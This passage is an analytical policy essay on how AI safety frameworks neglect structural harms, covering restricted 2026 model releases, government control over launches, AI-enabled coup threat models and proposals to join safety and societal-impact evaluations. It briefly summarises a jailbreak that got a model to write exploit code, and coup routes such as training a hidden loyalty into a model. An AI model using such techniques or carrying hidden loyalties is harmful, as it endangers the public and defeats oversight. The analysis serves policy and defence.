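The United States has long-running data for the fourth row. According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers' share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at about 70% of the economy. A lasting fall in both would be hard to dismiss.

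Rising wages would be weaker evidence against the thesis than they might seem. In the paper's simplified model, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do all of them. Falling employment among young people is no better as a test, because it is consistent with both the thesis and the views of most critics. Proponents and critics disagree about whether people can still do something about it.

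Researchers could test the alignment objection more quickly with a bargaining experiment. They could recruit several hundred tenants' associations about to negotiate with their landlords, and randomly assign the negotiations to four groups. A capable model would advise only the tenants in the first group, only the landlords in the second, both sides in the third and neither in the fourth. If tenants got better terms when both sides had a model than when neither did, that would suggest good advice for everyone helps the weaker side. If they got worse terms, even perfectly loyal models might speed up their users' loss of influence.

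## Whether safety measures concentrate power

In that experiment, tenants and landlords could both get a capable model. Such access became less certain between April and July 2026, when three leading releases were unavailable to most people for days or weeks, each time on safety grounds.

These cases test the claim that a safety assessment alone is enough to decide whether to release a model. If acting on a model's grade for hacking ability makes some companies or officials more powerful than others, the decision has consequences that the grade doesn't measure.

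### Who had the models, and who went without

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not release it to the public because it feared a rise in large AI-driven cyberattacks that year, Fortune (2026) reported. Eleven organizations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use for participants. It invited about 150 more organizations in June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

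Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, became available to everyone on June 9, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months before the public release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

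Three days later, Anthropic had cut off all its customers' access to both models. A letter from the Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

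Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has a stake in this account, and the government may have known more than it told the company. But a commentary in Lawfare reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, which is odd if those skills were the only reason. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order.

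Some American organizations got Mythos 5 back on June 26, but partners abroad had to wait longer. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that the European Union had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later. The US government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

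Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 government-approved companies received the model on June 26, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. The concern was again hacking, although the strongest version, Sol, was below OpenAI's Critical threshold. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack by itself, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The public rollout began on July 9, after the administration approved it, Quartz (2026) reported.

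| Model | Who had it during the restriction | Who went without | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations, with some 150 more invited in June | Everyone else | 9 weeks, until Fable 5 came out |
| Fable 5 | No customers | All customers | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | No customers at first, then some American organizations | Foreign partners for longest | 14 days for those American organizations |
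| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved companies | Everyone else | 13 days |

### What a place on the list was worth

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic says its hacking skill results directly from its general skill with software. When the company withheld the model's hacking skill, it also withheld that general skill. A firm on the list could have better programming help than its competitors could hire, at least if it used the model for ordinary work.

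Two things limited that advantage in April. First, Anthropic gave partners the model for defensive security work, and much of that work helped other people too. If Apple repairs a flaw in its phones, everyone who installs the update is safer. Second, nine weeks is a short time to take customers from a rival, even though JPMorganChase could use the model to search its own systems for flaws and a small regional bank could not.

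The choice of partners is a bigger problem for separate decisions. A high grade for hacking can justify giving access to only a few partners, but it doesn't determine which ones. Anthropic favoured organizations whose software many people depend on, which is sensible for preventing attacks but also favours companies that are already large. A developer that considered only safety would still give its partners an advantage, without having examined the effect.

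Better safeguards reduce the difficulty, since Anthropic no longer has to keep a whole model from the public because of one skill. When a classifier stops a request to Fable 5, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, while the rest of the user's work stays with Fable. The remaining burden falls mostly on defenders without special access. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a small hospital's only security engineer may be refused help that engineers at a vetted company would get.

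That gap remained after the emergency ended. In September, Anthropic again released Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### The government's new say over releases

The two interventions in June each lasted less than three weeks, too short to change markets much, but they did change who decides when a model is released. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary system for government testing and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But by July, OpenAI was waiting for the administration's approval before a launch, and Anthropic had promised officials more early access to its models and safeguards.

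The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system is now voluntary in name only. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate but objects to the secrecy. It suggests that under unpublished rules, officials could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and turn down its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to find out if either happened. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in October that the government still hadn't published its framework, and that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether it barred companies from sharing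 them with foreign governments.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares this with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers set out publicly in the AI Act. RUSI also worries about capture. Without a common standard, each company negotiates with Washington alone, and one that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk is in a poor position to refuse. The government also uses the models it restricts. Chatham House notes that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries.

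These cases are weaker evidence against a developer's separate decisions than the April one, because OpenAI's own grade for GPT-5.6 did not require so narrow a release. They show more clearly how a government can use a safety justification. Dangerous capabilities are a real reason for secrecy, since a full account of how someone bypassed a safeguard would help attackers, but that secrecy also makes it hard to tell a sound restriction from a political one.

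### The danger of giving everyone access

If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to anyone willing to pay in April, no bank would have had a head start over another, but criminals would have had the model on the same day as the maintainers whose software they wanted to attack. In late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets, according to RUSI.

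The widest access comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer loses control of a model's weights after publishing them. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for all its customers in response to a letter, but nobody could switch off a model that many people had already downloaded. A company can therefore correct a release that was too narrow far more easily than one that was too wide, which is a good reason to begin with a short list of users when a model's capabilities are uncertain.

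The list may not work for long. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that downloadable models trail the leaders in hacking by six to seven months. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, downloadable models would have matched its hacking skills between early October and early November. The gap in general ability may be shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December, machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed ones. RUSI is sceptical of such figures and calls the data "proof-challenged", and different tests give different lags. Models that companies haven't released may be further ahead.

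A short lag weakens both the case for a restriction and the case against it. As an invented example, suppose defenders with early access repair 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month, while a software firm on the list takes 2% of a rival's remaining customers each month. With a three-month lag, the defenders repair 27% of the flaws and the rival loses 6% of its customers. With an eighteen-month lag, the defenders repair 85% and the rival loses 30%.

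Even a brief restriction can do lasting good, because a repaired flaw usually stays repaired. Its distributional harm depends on how hard it is to undo what the favoured group did during its lead. For example, customers who switched to that group may switch back once the lead ends, or they may have signed ten-year contracts.

The power gained by restricting access may also be short-lived, because the people excluded can switch to other models. After the June order, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to another Lawfare article. War on the Rocks argues that each unpredictable pause in American access pushes companies and governments towards Chinese models that are cheaper and nearly as good. Switching limits how much power Washington or a single developer can gain, but it harms safety if the alternative is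 an open-weight model whose safeguards a user can remove.

### When a few months would be enough

An AI-enabled coup would not need a long lead. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Like Drago and Laine, they think AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate can stop a takeover today.

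The report describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and troops with AI systems that obey only the leadership. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which the army or the civil service then adopts without knowing about the loyalty. Or a few people could have exclusive access to models much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and act before others caught up.

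The danger of a coup depends partly on what a model can do. Testers can examine before release whether it can break into a military network or plan a complicated operation, and companies already test for hacking. A coup would also be misuse by identifiable people, unlike the unplanned loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

But the conditions that make a coup possible can be a structural harm. Imagine that a country's army buys its drones and planning software from one AI company because they are the best value. The ministries follow, since they want systems that work together, and the company's competitors close. Nobody has misused anything or plotted, yet the company's chief executive could now attempt a coup that would have been hopeless ten years earlier. The same model would be much less dangerous in a country with four competing suppliers and an army of human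 soldiers. A safety team would record the model's skills and an economist would record a concentrated market, but neither would have measured the danger that comes from the combination.

Guarding a model's weights and limiting its release keep it from terrorists and foreign spies, but also leave a handful of insiders as the only people who can use it. Chatham House points out that holding a model back just before release doesn't slow development, so the company's staff may already be using its successor. Anthropic's November decision to stop the general release of new advanced models could concentrate power in this way if its staff keep using them.

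Anthropic recommends in its policy that, once AI can automate research, a developer make a strong argument that even malicious staff with the highest level of access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. That would probably mean an internal usage policy, and controls or monitoring to stop anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round it. Anthropic also notes that internal tools are often less restricted than the products customers see.

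This is one of the measures Anthropic recommends only for the industry as a whole. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees. It also promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. But the chief executive is one of the two people who make the final decision about those reports, so the arrangement depends on the board, the staff and outside reviewers being willing to object.

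OpenAI tightened access for insiders when it could not rule out a Critical grade for Astra. It restricted the networks and tools the model could reach, paused internal work that did not meet the new standards, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, even during training. The monitors look for risky actions and misalignment. It is unclear whether they would catch an executive misusing a model that was faithfully following instructions. No company's internal controls would offer much protection if a government ordered it to hand over exclusive use of a model.

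### Can rules keep restrictions temporary?

Defenders of restricted releases can reply that none of this requires wider access to dangerous models. A company can set an end date for a restriction, monitor how partners use the model, and admit more partners under published criteria. Davidson and colleagues themselves recommend that several independent groups share access to powerful capabilities so that each can check the others. Such sharing is compatible with keeping the capabilities from the general public.

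The 2026 restrictions ended fairly quickly, but no public rule required them to. The Center for American Progress proposes a more formal process, in which Congress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI said in June that government approval of this kind shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and partners abroad.

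Anthropic has also proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which could stop a government or a company from treating a minor one as an emergency. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much more work an attacker must do, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score very low for added capability because weaker models did the same things without it. A government that had agreed to this scale beforehand would have had to explain why it was withdrawing the model despite the low score.

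This reply supports restrictions better than it supports separate decisions. A company that writes admission rules to avoid favouring large firms is considering more than safety. It could still keep most of the work separate by having one team write the rules in advance and another apply them when a model gets a high grade. Each release would then follow from the safety assessment, but the first team would have considered power before any emergency.

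Access records could show how much the problem matters. For each restricted model, a developer could publish the size and country of each organization it admitted, the date it admitted them, and the number of applicants it turned away. Researchers could compare Anthropic's April partners with the roughly 150 it invited in June. If the April group had fewer break-ins or gained customers, and kept that lead a year after Fable 5 came out, a restriction of a few weeks would have shifted power for much longer. The April group included some of the world's largest companies, so a fair comparison would have to match organizations by size and industry.

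For government lists, researchers could check whether political donors got access sooner than other companies with similar security needs. They would need the names of rejected applicants, which the administration has not disclosed. To assess the danger from insiders, they would need records of how long a company's staff use each model before anyone outside can, what they use it for, and whether anyone has ever refused an executive's request.

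## Who evaluates societal impact and how the two evaluations could be joined

Leaving societal impact out of a frontier safety framework does little harm if someone evaluates that impact elsewhere. To find out how often anyone does, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) collected 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, mostly from academics and other outsiders. For the same paper, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, they also interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that build models.

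### What developers and outsiders report

Reuel and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. On bias, for example, a report got 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 1 if it said only that the model could be biased, 2 if it gave a test result without much explanation of the test, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to interpret the result.

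Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison is a little unfair to developers. The researchers found outside sources by searching for evaluations of each subject and mostly kept peer-reviewed papers, so outside sources usually entered the sample because they had a result to report. A developer's report counted even if it ignored all seven subjects. Still, the developers' average was below 1, which means their typical entry was less informative than a vague mention.

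| Developer | All seven subjects | Bias | Environmental cost | Data and moderation labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 1.18 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 1.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Reporting has also become less detailed. The four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 for reporting on environmental impact, and the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Some of that decline could reflect a change in which companies were releasing models, but Reuel and colleagues found declines within companies too. Meta described its tests for bias in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely for its latest. Average scores for reporting on bias fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then recovered to 1.09 in the third. With so few models in a quarter, one or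 two thorough developers could account for the recovery.

The interviews suggest that developers could report more than they do. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Another said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews can't establish how common these attitudes are, but the attitudes fit the scores, which show the most consistent attention to sensitive content, a problem that can quickly embarrass a company's customers.

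Outsiders can't fill all the gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer knows how many data labellers it hired, in which countries and on what terms. Only 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned these workers. Even developers sometimes lack the information they need. One interviewee complained that some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal a data centre's postal code, which matters for estimating its emissions.

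The survey covers labour only in this narrow sense. It leaves out the jobs that models take over, inequality and the concentration of authority because these effects depend on how people use a model. Reuel and colleagues reason that developers of general-purpose models often don't know enough about each use to evaluate it. That is sensible for a study of release reports, but a developer could score 3 on every subject without having examined how its model would affect translators. The researchers also exclude reports by METR and similar evaluators because they cover subjects like biosecurity, so the survey separates safety from societal impact in much the same way as the companies do.

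### Company research on jobs and society

Some developers do study the effects that the survey leaves out. Anthropic tracks AI adoption across the labour market in its Economic Index, and its Societal Impacts team publishes data on jobs and elections. The team also built a tool to find patterns in how people use Claude without compromising their privacy, and another to interview users. OpenAI built GDPval, and Google DeepMind ran its manipulation studies. Outsiders could hardly have done some of this work, because they don't have access to users' conversations.

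None of the three companies has published a finding about jobs that would require it to delay a release. Anthropic came closest to explaining why in its first Risk Report, from February 2026. An appendix lists the Economic Index among research on risks outside the company's priority threats. Anthropic chooses those priorities by how likely and how damaging a threat is, whether AI clearly adds to it, and whether history makes it plausible. It also considers how hard the threat would be to notice early and respond to, since prevention matters most when there is little warning.

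Mass unemployment does badly on that last criterion, because payroll data would give some warning. Gradual disempowerment arguably does well on it, since nobody knows which indicator would show in time that people were permanently losing influence. Anthropic therefore has a better reason under its criteria to investigate disempowerment than job losses, although it could reply that disempowerment is too speculative to meet the other criteria.

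A worrying result from societal research could still delay a release informally, for instance if an Anthropic executive alarmed by the Economic Index postponed a launch. Google's work on manipulation shows a more dependable way for such research to affect a release. The company first reclassified manipulation as a safety risk and set a threshold for it, against which it could then judge the research results.

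### What European and Californian law requires

If regulation is one of the few things that make companies run these evaluations, it matters which harms the law covers. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, restates the essential parts of the legal definition. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the European market, and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model.

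The drafters then list five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "society as a whole". When companies look for risks, they must draw on examples that include economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. European law therefore formally covers structural harm, which none of the three company frameworks grades.

The code specifies only four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Each company decides for itself whether any other risk is systemic.

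Under the code, a company whose model runs in most of a country's ministries should put concentration of power on its initial list of risks. It should then consider what could cause it, including the number of business users and how vulnerable the social environment is. If the company concludes that the risk is systemic, it has to write scenarios, gather evidence, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and say in advance how much risk it will accept. For the four specified risks, it must define that limit by measurable levels of capability. For other risks, if capability levels don't suit, it may use different criteria, such as the share of ministries that could still work without the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model until it has fixed the problem.

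But the company could also stop at the first step by arguing that ministries would depend just as much on last year's model, so the risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities. The same argument would exclude most job losses, since translators were losing work to models that are now obsolete. It is weaker against gradual disempowerment, which requires AI that can compete with people in nearly every role.

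The code is still less restrictive than OpenAI's filter, which requires a harm to be either instantaneous or irremediable. The code treats speed and irreversibility as making a risk more likely to be systemic, but requires neither.

Outsiders may never find out how a company reasoned. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies set their own level of acceptable risk, although they must set it before a release and can't adjust it to suit the release. They only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only under limited conditions. OpenAI's public summary of its framework covers only the four specified risks, though the full version that regulators receive may cover more.

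California's SB 53 is narrower. OpenAI, which wrote the same document to comply with it, lists more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses "arising from a single incident" as examples of severe harm. An attacker who used a model to destroy $1.2 billion worth of equipment would meet that threshold. But if 40,000 bookkeepers each lost $50,000 a year because thousands of firms had bought the same model, their combined loss of $2 billion a year wouldn't qualify, because no single incident caused it and wages aren't property.

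| Rule | What counts | Could structural harm count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act's definition of systemic risk | Harm specific to the most advanced models that can spread at scale | Yes, if it is specific to those models |
| Code of practice, examples to consider | Economic security, democracy, concentration of power and others | Yes, if the company judges the risk systemic |
| Code of practice, specified risks | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Hardly |
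| SB 53, as OpenAI applies it | Deaths or losses from a single incident | No |

The Act's duties for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, about three weeks after the Commission released the code. The code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company which follows it complies with the Act. CSET reports that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI supported the code and that Meta refused to sign it. By May 2026, OpenAI was treating both the European and Californian rules as baseline legal requirements. Anthropic writes in its July policy that it addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

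### Four ways to join the evaluations

Neither company practice nor the law currently requires anyone to present a safety grade and a forecast of societal impact together. There are several ways to connect them. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

| Design | Who measures what | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Structural thresholds in company frameworks | Each developer measures how much its customers depend on its models | The developer passes a limit that it set in advance |
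| Two assessments, one release decision | A safety team and a societal impact team at the developer assess the same model | Either team reports a serious problem before release |
| Public monitoring | A public body tracks jobs, opinion and dependence across all models | An indicator passes a published level, and the government acts |
| Limits on pace | A regulator measures how fast capabilities are growing | Growth exceeds the permitted rate |

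### Structural thresholds in company frameworks

A developer can count its customers, although it can't observe most job losses. Under a framework, it might commit to stop taking on a country's tax and benefit decisions once its models handle 30% of them, until the offices have shown that they can run for two weeks without the models. The developer would have the data it needs, and the safeguard would limit the government's dependence on it, because a government that can still do its own work can change suppliers or stop using AI.

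This has some precedent in current practice. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system, and the European code permits criteria not based on capability.

A limit on each supplier doesn't cap the government's total dependence on AI. If two suppliers each handle 29% of the government's decisions, neither has passed its limit, but the government depends on AI for 58% of them. Lowering the limit to 10% would catch both, but it would also stop a small supplier that had just won its first large contract and might have become an alternative to the other two.

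Companies would also be under heavy pressure to move the limit. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's review of Anthropic's August report, predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. That prediction concerns dangers such as biological weapons, where everyone agrees that the outcome would be terrible. A developer would pass a limit on dependence by winning more business, and each new contract with a tax office looks harmless by itself. For structural harm, a limit that the developer both sets and enforces is probably too weak, although one written into government contracts might work.

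### Two assessments and one release decision

Outside AI, organisations often weigh different kinds of consequence together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes two international standards that define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on their objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

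Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 because it puts protecting people's lives and physical integrity first. They also observe that an organisation decides at the planning stage which impacts to emphasise, whom to consult and how much risk to accept. A company that leaves out unemployment at that stage is unlikely to consider it just before a release.

Anthropic's Risk Reports combine the two approaches. The company assesses particular dangers much as Guide 51 would suggest, then has to explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risks, which is closer to ISO 31000. This process is the closest that any of the three companies comes to a joint evaluation.

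In the February report, Anthropic describes benefits over about four pages, then concludes in a short paragraph that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test". Most of the benefits come from the company's position at the frontier, and few from any particular model. They include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, software connections that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, safety methods that other developers could copy, and advice to policymakers.

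Anthropic weighs the benefits to society against catastrophic risks and the possibility that it speeds up the whole industry, which it calls difficult to analyse. In the August report, according to thezvi, it says this can happen when rivals copy its models' outputs, use Claude in their own research or pick up its ideas, and when its success attracts investment. The February report also includes one plainly political danger, that automated research could upset the balance of power within countries as well as between them. But its table of contents has no section on employment, public opinion or customers' dependence on AI. Anthropic's test thus mostly leaves out the ordinary societal costs.

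Anthropic does count its research on jobs as a benefit. It lists its data on how AI could affect the job market among the ways it informs the world, and by thezvi's account the August report counts "engaging with risks of labor market disruption" in Anthropic's favour. Informing people about job losses is useful. But if the Economic Index showed next year that AI had put a million people out of work, publishing that finding would still count in favour of continuing, and the test as it stands would not count the job losses themselves.

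It's also hard to tell what would make the company fail its own test. Between February and August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that after discovering the gap in its filters, the company also retroactively raised one of its February risk ratings from "very low" to "low".

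Both reports concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. That may be correct, since the risks are low, but neither report states how high the risks would have to be to outweigh the benefits. thezvi, who can see both sides of the argument, says that Anthropic "cannot be objective about this".

The procedure does little to correct for that. Two executives approve each report. They need the agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, only if the company's case depends heavily on how much risk other developers are already creating. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to judge a report's information and reasoning and to recommend ways of reducing risk, but its instructions don't include checking the benefits.

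In a fuller version, a societal impact team would write its own assessment of each major model, with forecasts for jobs, competition and dependence. The board would read it together with the safety assessment and respond in writing to both. For example, the safety team might recommend limiting a model with strong hacking skills to 100 vetted firms, and the societal impact team might reply that 90 of those firms are the largest in their industries. The board could address both concerns without measuring them on a common scale. It could keep the limit, reserve 30 places for smaller firms and set a date for reviewing the list.

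This arrangement could make safety decisions worse, because once benefits count, a company can use them to excuse a higher risk. Suppose it thinks a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people, an average of 1,000 deaths, and expects the same model to save 2,000 lives through medical research. The release passes. If testers then raise the chance to 1 in 2,500, the average becomes 4,000 deaths and the release fails, unless the estimate of lives saved also rises, say to 5,000. Estimates of future medical discoveries are so vague that somebody would probably find a reason to raise it. Anthropic expects that its section on benefits may have to carry more weight if the risks rise.

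A rule that let the societal assessment add conditions to a release, but never relax one that the safety team had imposed, would prevent this. The added conditions could require the company to publish its forecast of job losses six months ahead, or to offer the model to a bank's smaller rivals on the same day. Such conditions largely avoid the objection that a software company has no right to decide how much unemployment a country bears, since they affect how the company releases a model and leave the larger choice to governments. The rule would make some releases slower and more expensive, and a company under pressure from rivals might not keep it for long unless the law required it.

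A joint release decision also has no effect on a model the company never releases. Anthropic told Axios that "Model 2", which appears to be more capable than Mythos 5, was one of many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Anthropic's staff use the model heavily for coding and for generating data. Any effect this use has on the speed of AI research or on Anthropic's hiring of junior engineers happens without a release for anybody to assess.

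### Public monitoring of all models together

A labour ministry can notice that firms have stopped hiring bookkeepers without knowing which model replaced the bookkeepers. A public body could combine payroll records with surveys and with developers' data on who uses their models and for what. Kasirzadeh's proposed network of monitoring bodies is similar.

This design is better suited to evaluating structural harm than anything a single company could do. The body could see that two suppliers with 29% each have a combined share of 58%. It could also compare countries and examine models that evaluators neglect. Reuel and colleagues found that outside researchers concentrate on popular models, mostly American and Chinese ones, and know little about the rest.

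A statistics office would need legal power to demand data. The release reports suggest that developers won't volunteer figures that make them look bad, and the European code largely leaves each company to monitor its own models after release. If the office could require every large developer to report monthly use by country, industry and type of task, it would know more about AI's effect on work than any developer does now. It would also know a lot about private companies' business, so it would need confidentiality rules as strict as those for tax records.

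By the time a government responds to a model's effects, the model may be long out of date. A developer might release a model in January, and its customers might reorganize by October. The payroll figures would show the change in the spring, and a parliament might pass a law the following year. Governments can shorten the delay by deciding on the response beforehand. American states already extend unemployment benefits automatically when unemployment passes a set rate. A similar rule could pay for retraining whenever young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 25% behind the rest. The American gap is 19% and would reach that level in roughly a year and a half if it kept widening as it has.

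Automatic rules help workers after the fact but don't restore influence that people have already lost, which is monitoring's greatest weakness against gradual disempowerment. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies will have less reason to fund the monitoring body, believe its figures or act on them. Monitoring therefore has to start, and the responses have to become law, while governments still depend on people's work and votes.

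The body could also serve safety. A security agency could use the same data to check whether power companies had dismissed the engineers who could restore a grid by hand, and so estimate where an attack would do the most damage. Separate teams would still measure models' hacking skill and employment, but someone would be responsible for noticing when job losses made that skill more dangerous.

### Limits on the pace of capability growth

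The other three designs try to identify particular harms. A limit on the pace of capability growth acts on something nearly all those harms have in common, just as a tax on alcohol reduces both crashes and liver disease, so nobody would have to prove which model had caused which harm. Suppose schools, courts and tax offices need four years to adapt to a rise of 40 points on some index of AI capability. If the index rises by 20 points a year, they get two years. A limit of 10 points a year would give them four, and would give safety teams the same two extra years to develop safeguards.

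Transformer reported in December 2026 that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits of this kind. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably see models like Model 2 that never go on sale. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the industry moved at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, about twice the earlier rate, it would make about as much progress in those 18 months as the earlier rate would have produced in three years.

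Anthropic has made a much weaker commitment. It promises to delay development and release as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but the promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. This condition makes sense for a company that can't control its rivals, but it means the promise doesn't apply when competition is closest. The promise also covers only catastrophic risk, so mass unemployment wouldn't trigger it.

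A regulator would first have to choose a measure. Pretraining loss misses what models learn in later training, and broader indices depend on which tasks their designers include. Developers would learn to improve whatever the index left out. A limit in one country would also put its developers behind those elsewhere unless other governments agreed to similar limits. Checking compliance would require inspecting work that companies and armies keep secret.

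Even a perfectly enforced limit on AI development would not prevent much of the societal impact, because firms take years to make full use of the models they already have. If capabilities stopped growing tomorrow, the many French firms that have adopted generative AI with little economic effect so far would keep reorganizing, and some would find that they needed fewer people. A pause helps defenders against hacking as long as they keep repairing flaws, and it gives governments time to deal with the effects on jobs, though they could easily waste it. A regulator that slowed AI development would still need the payroll data and the records of dependence to know whether anyone was using the extra time.
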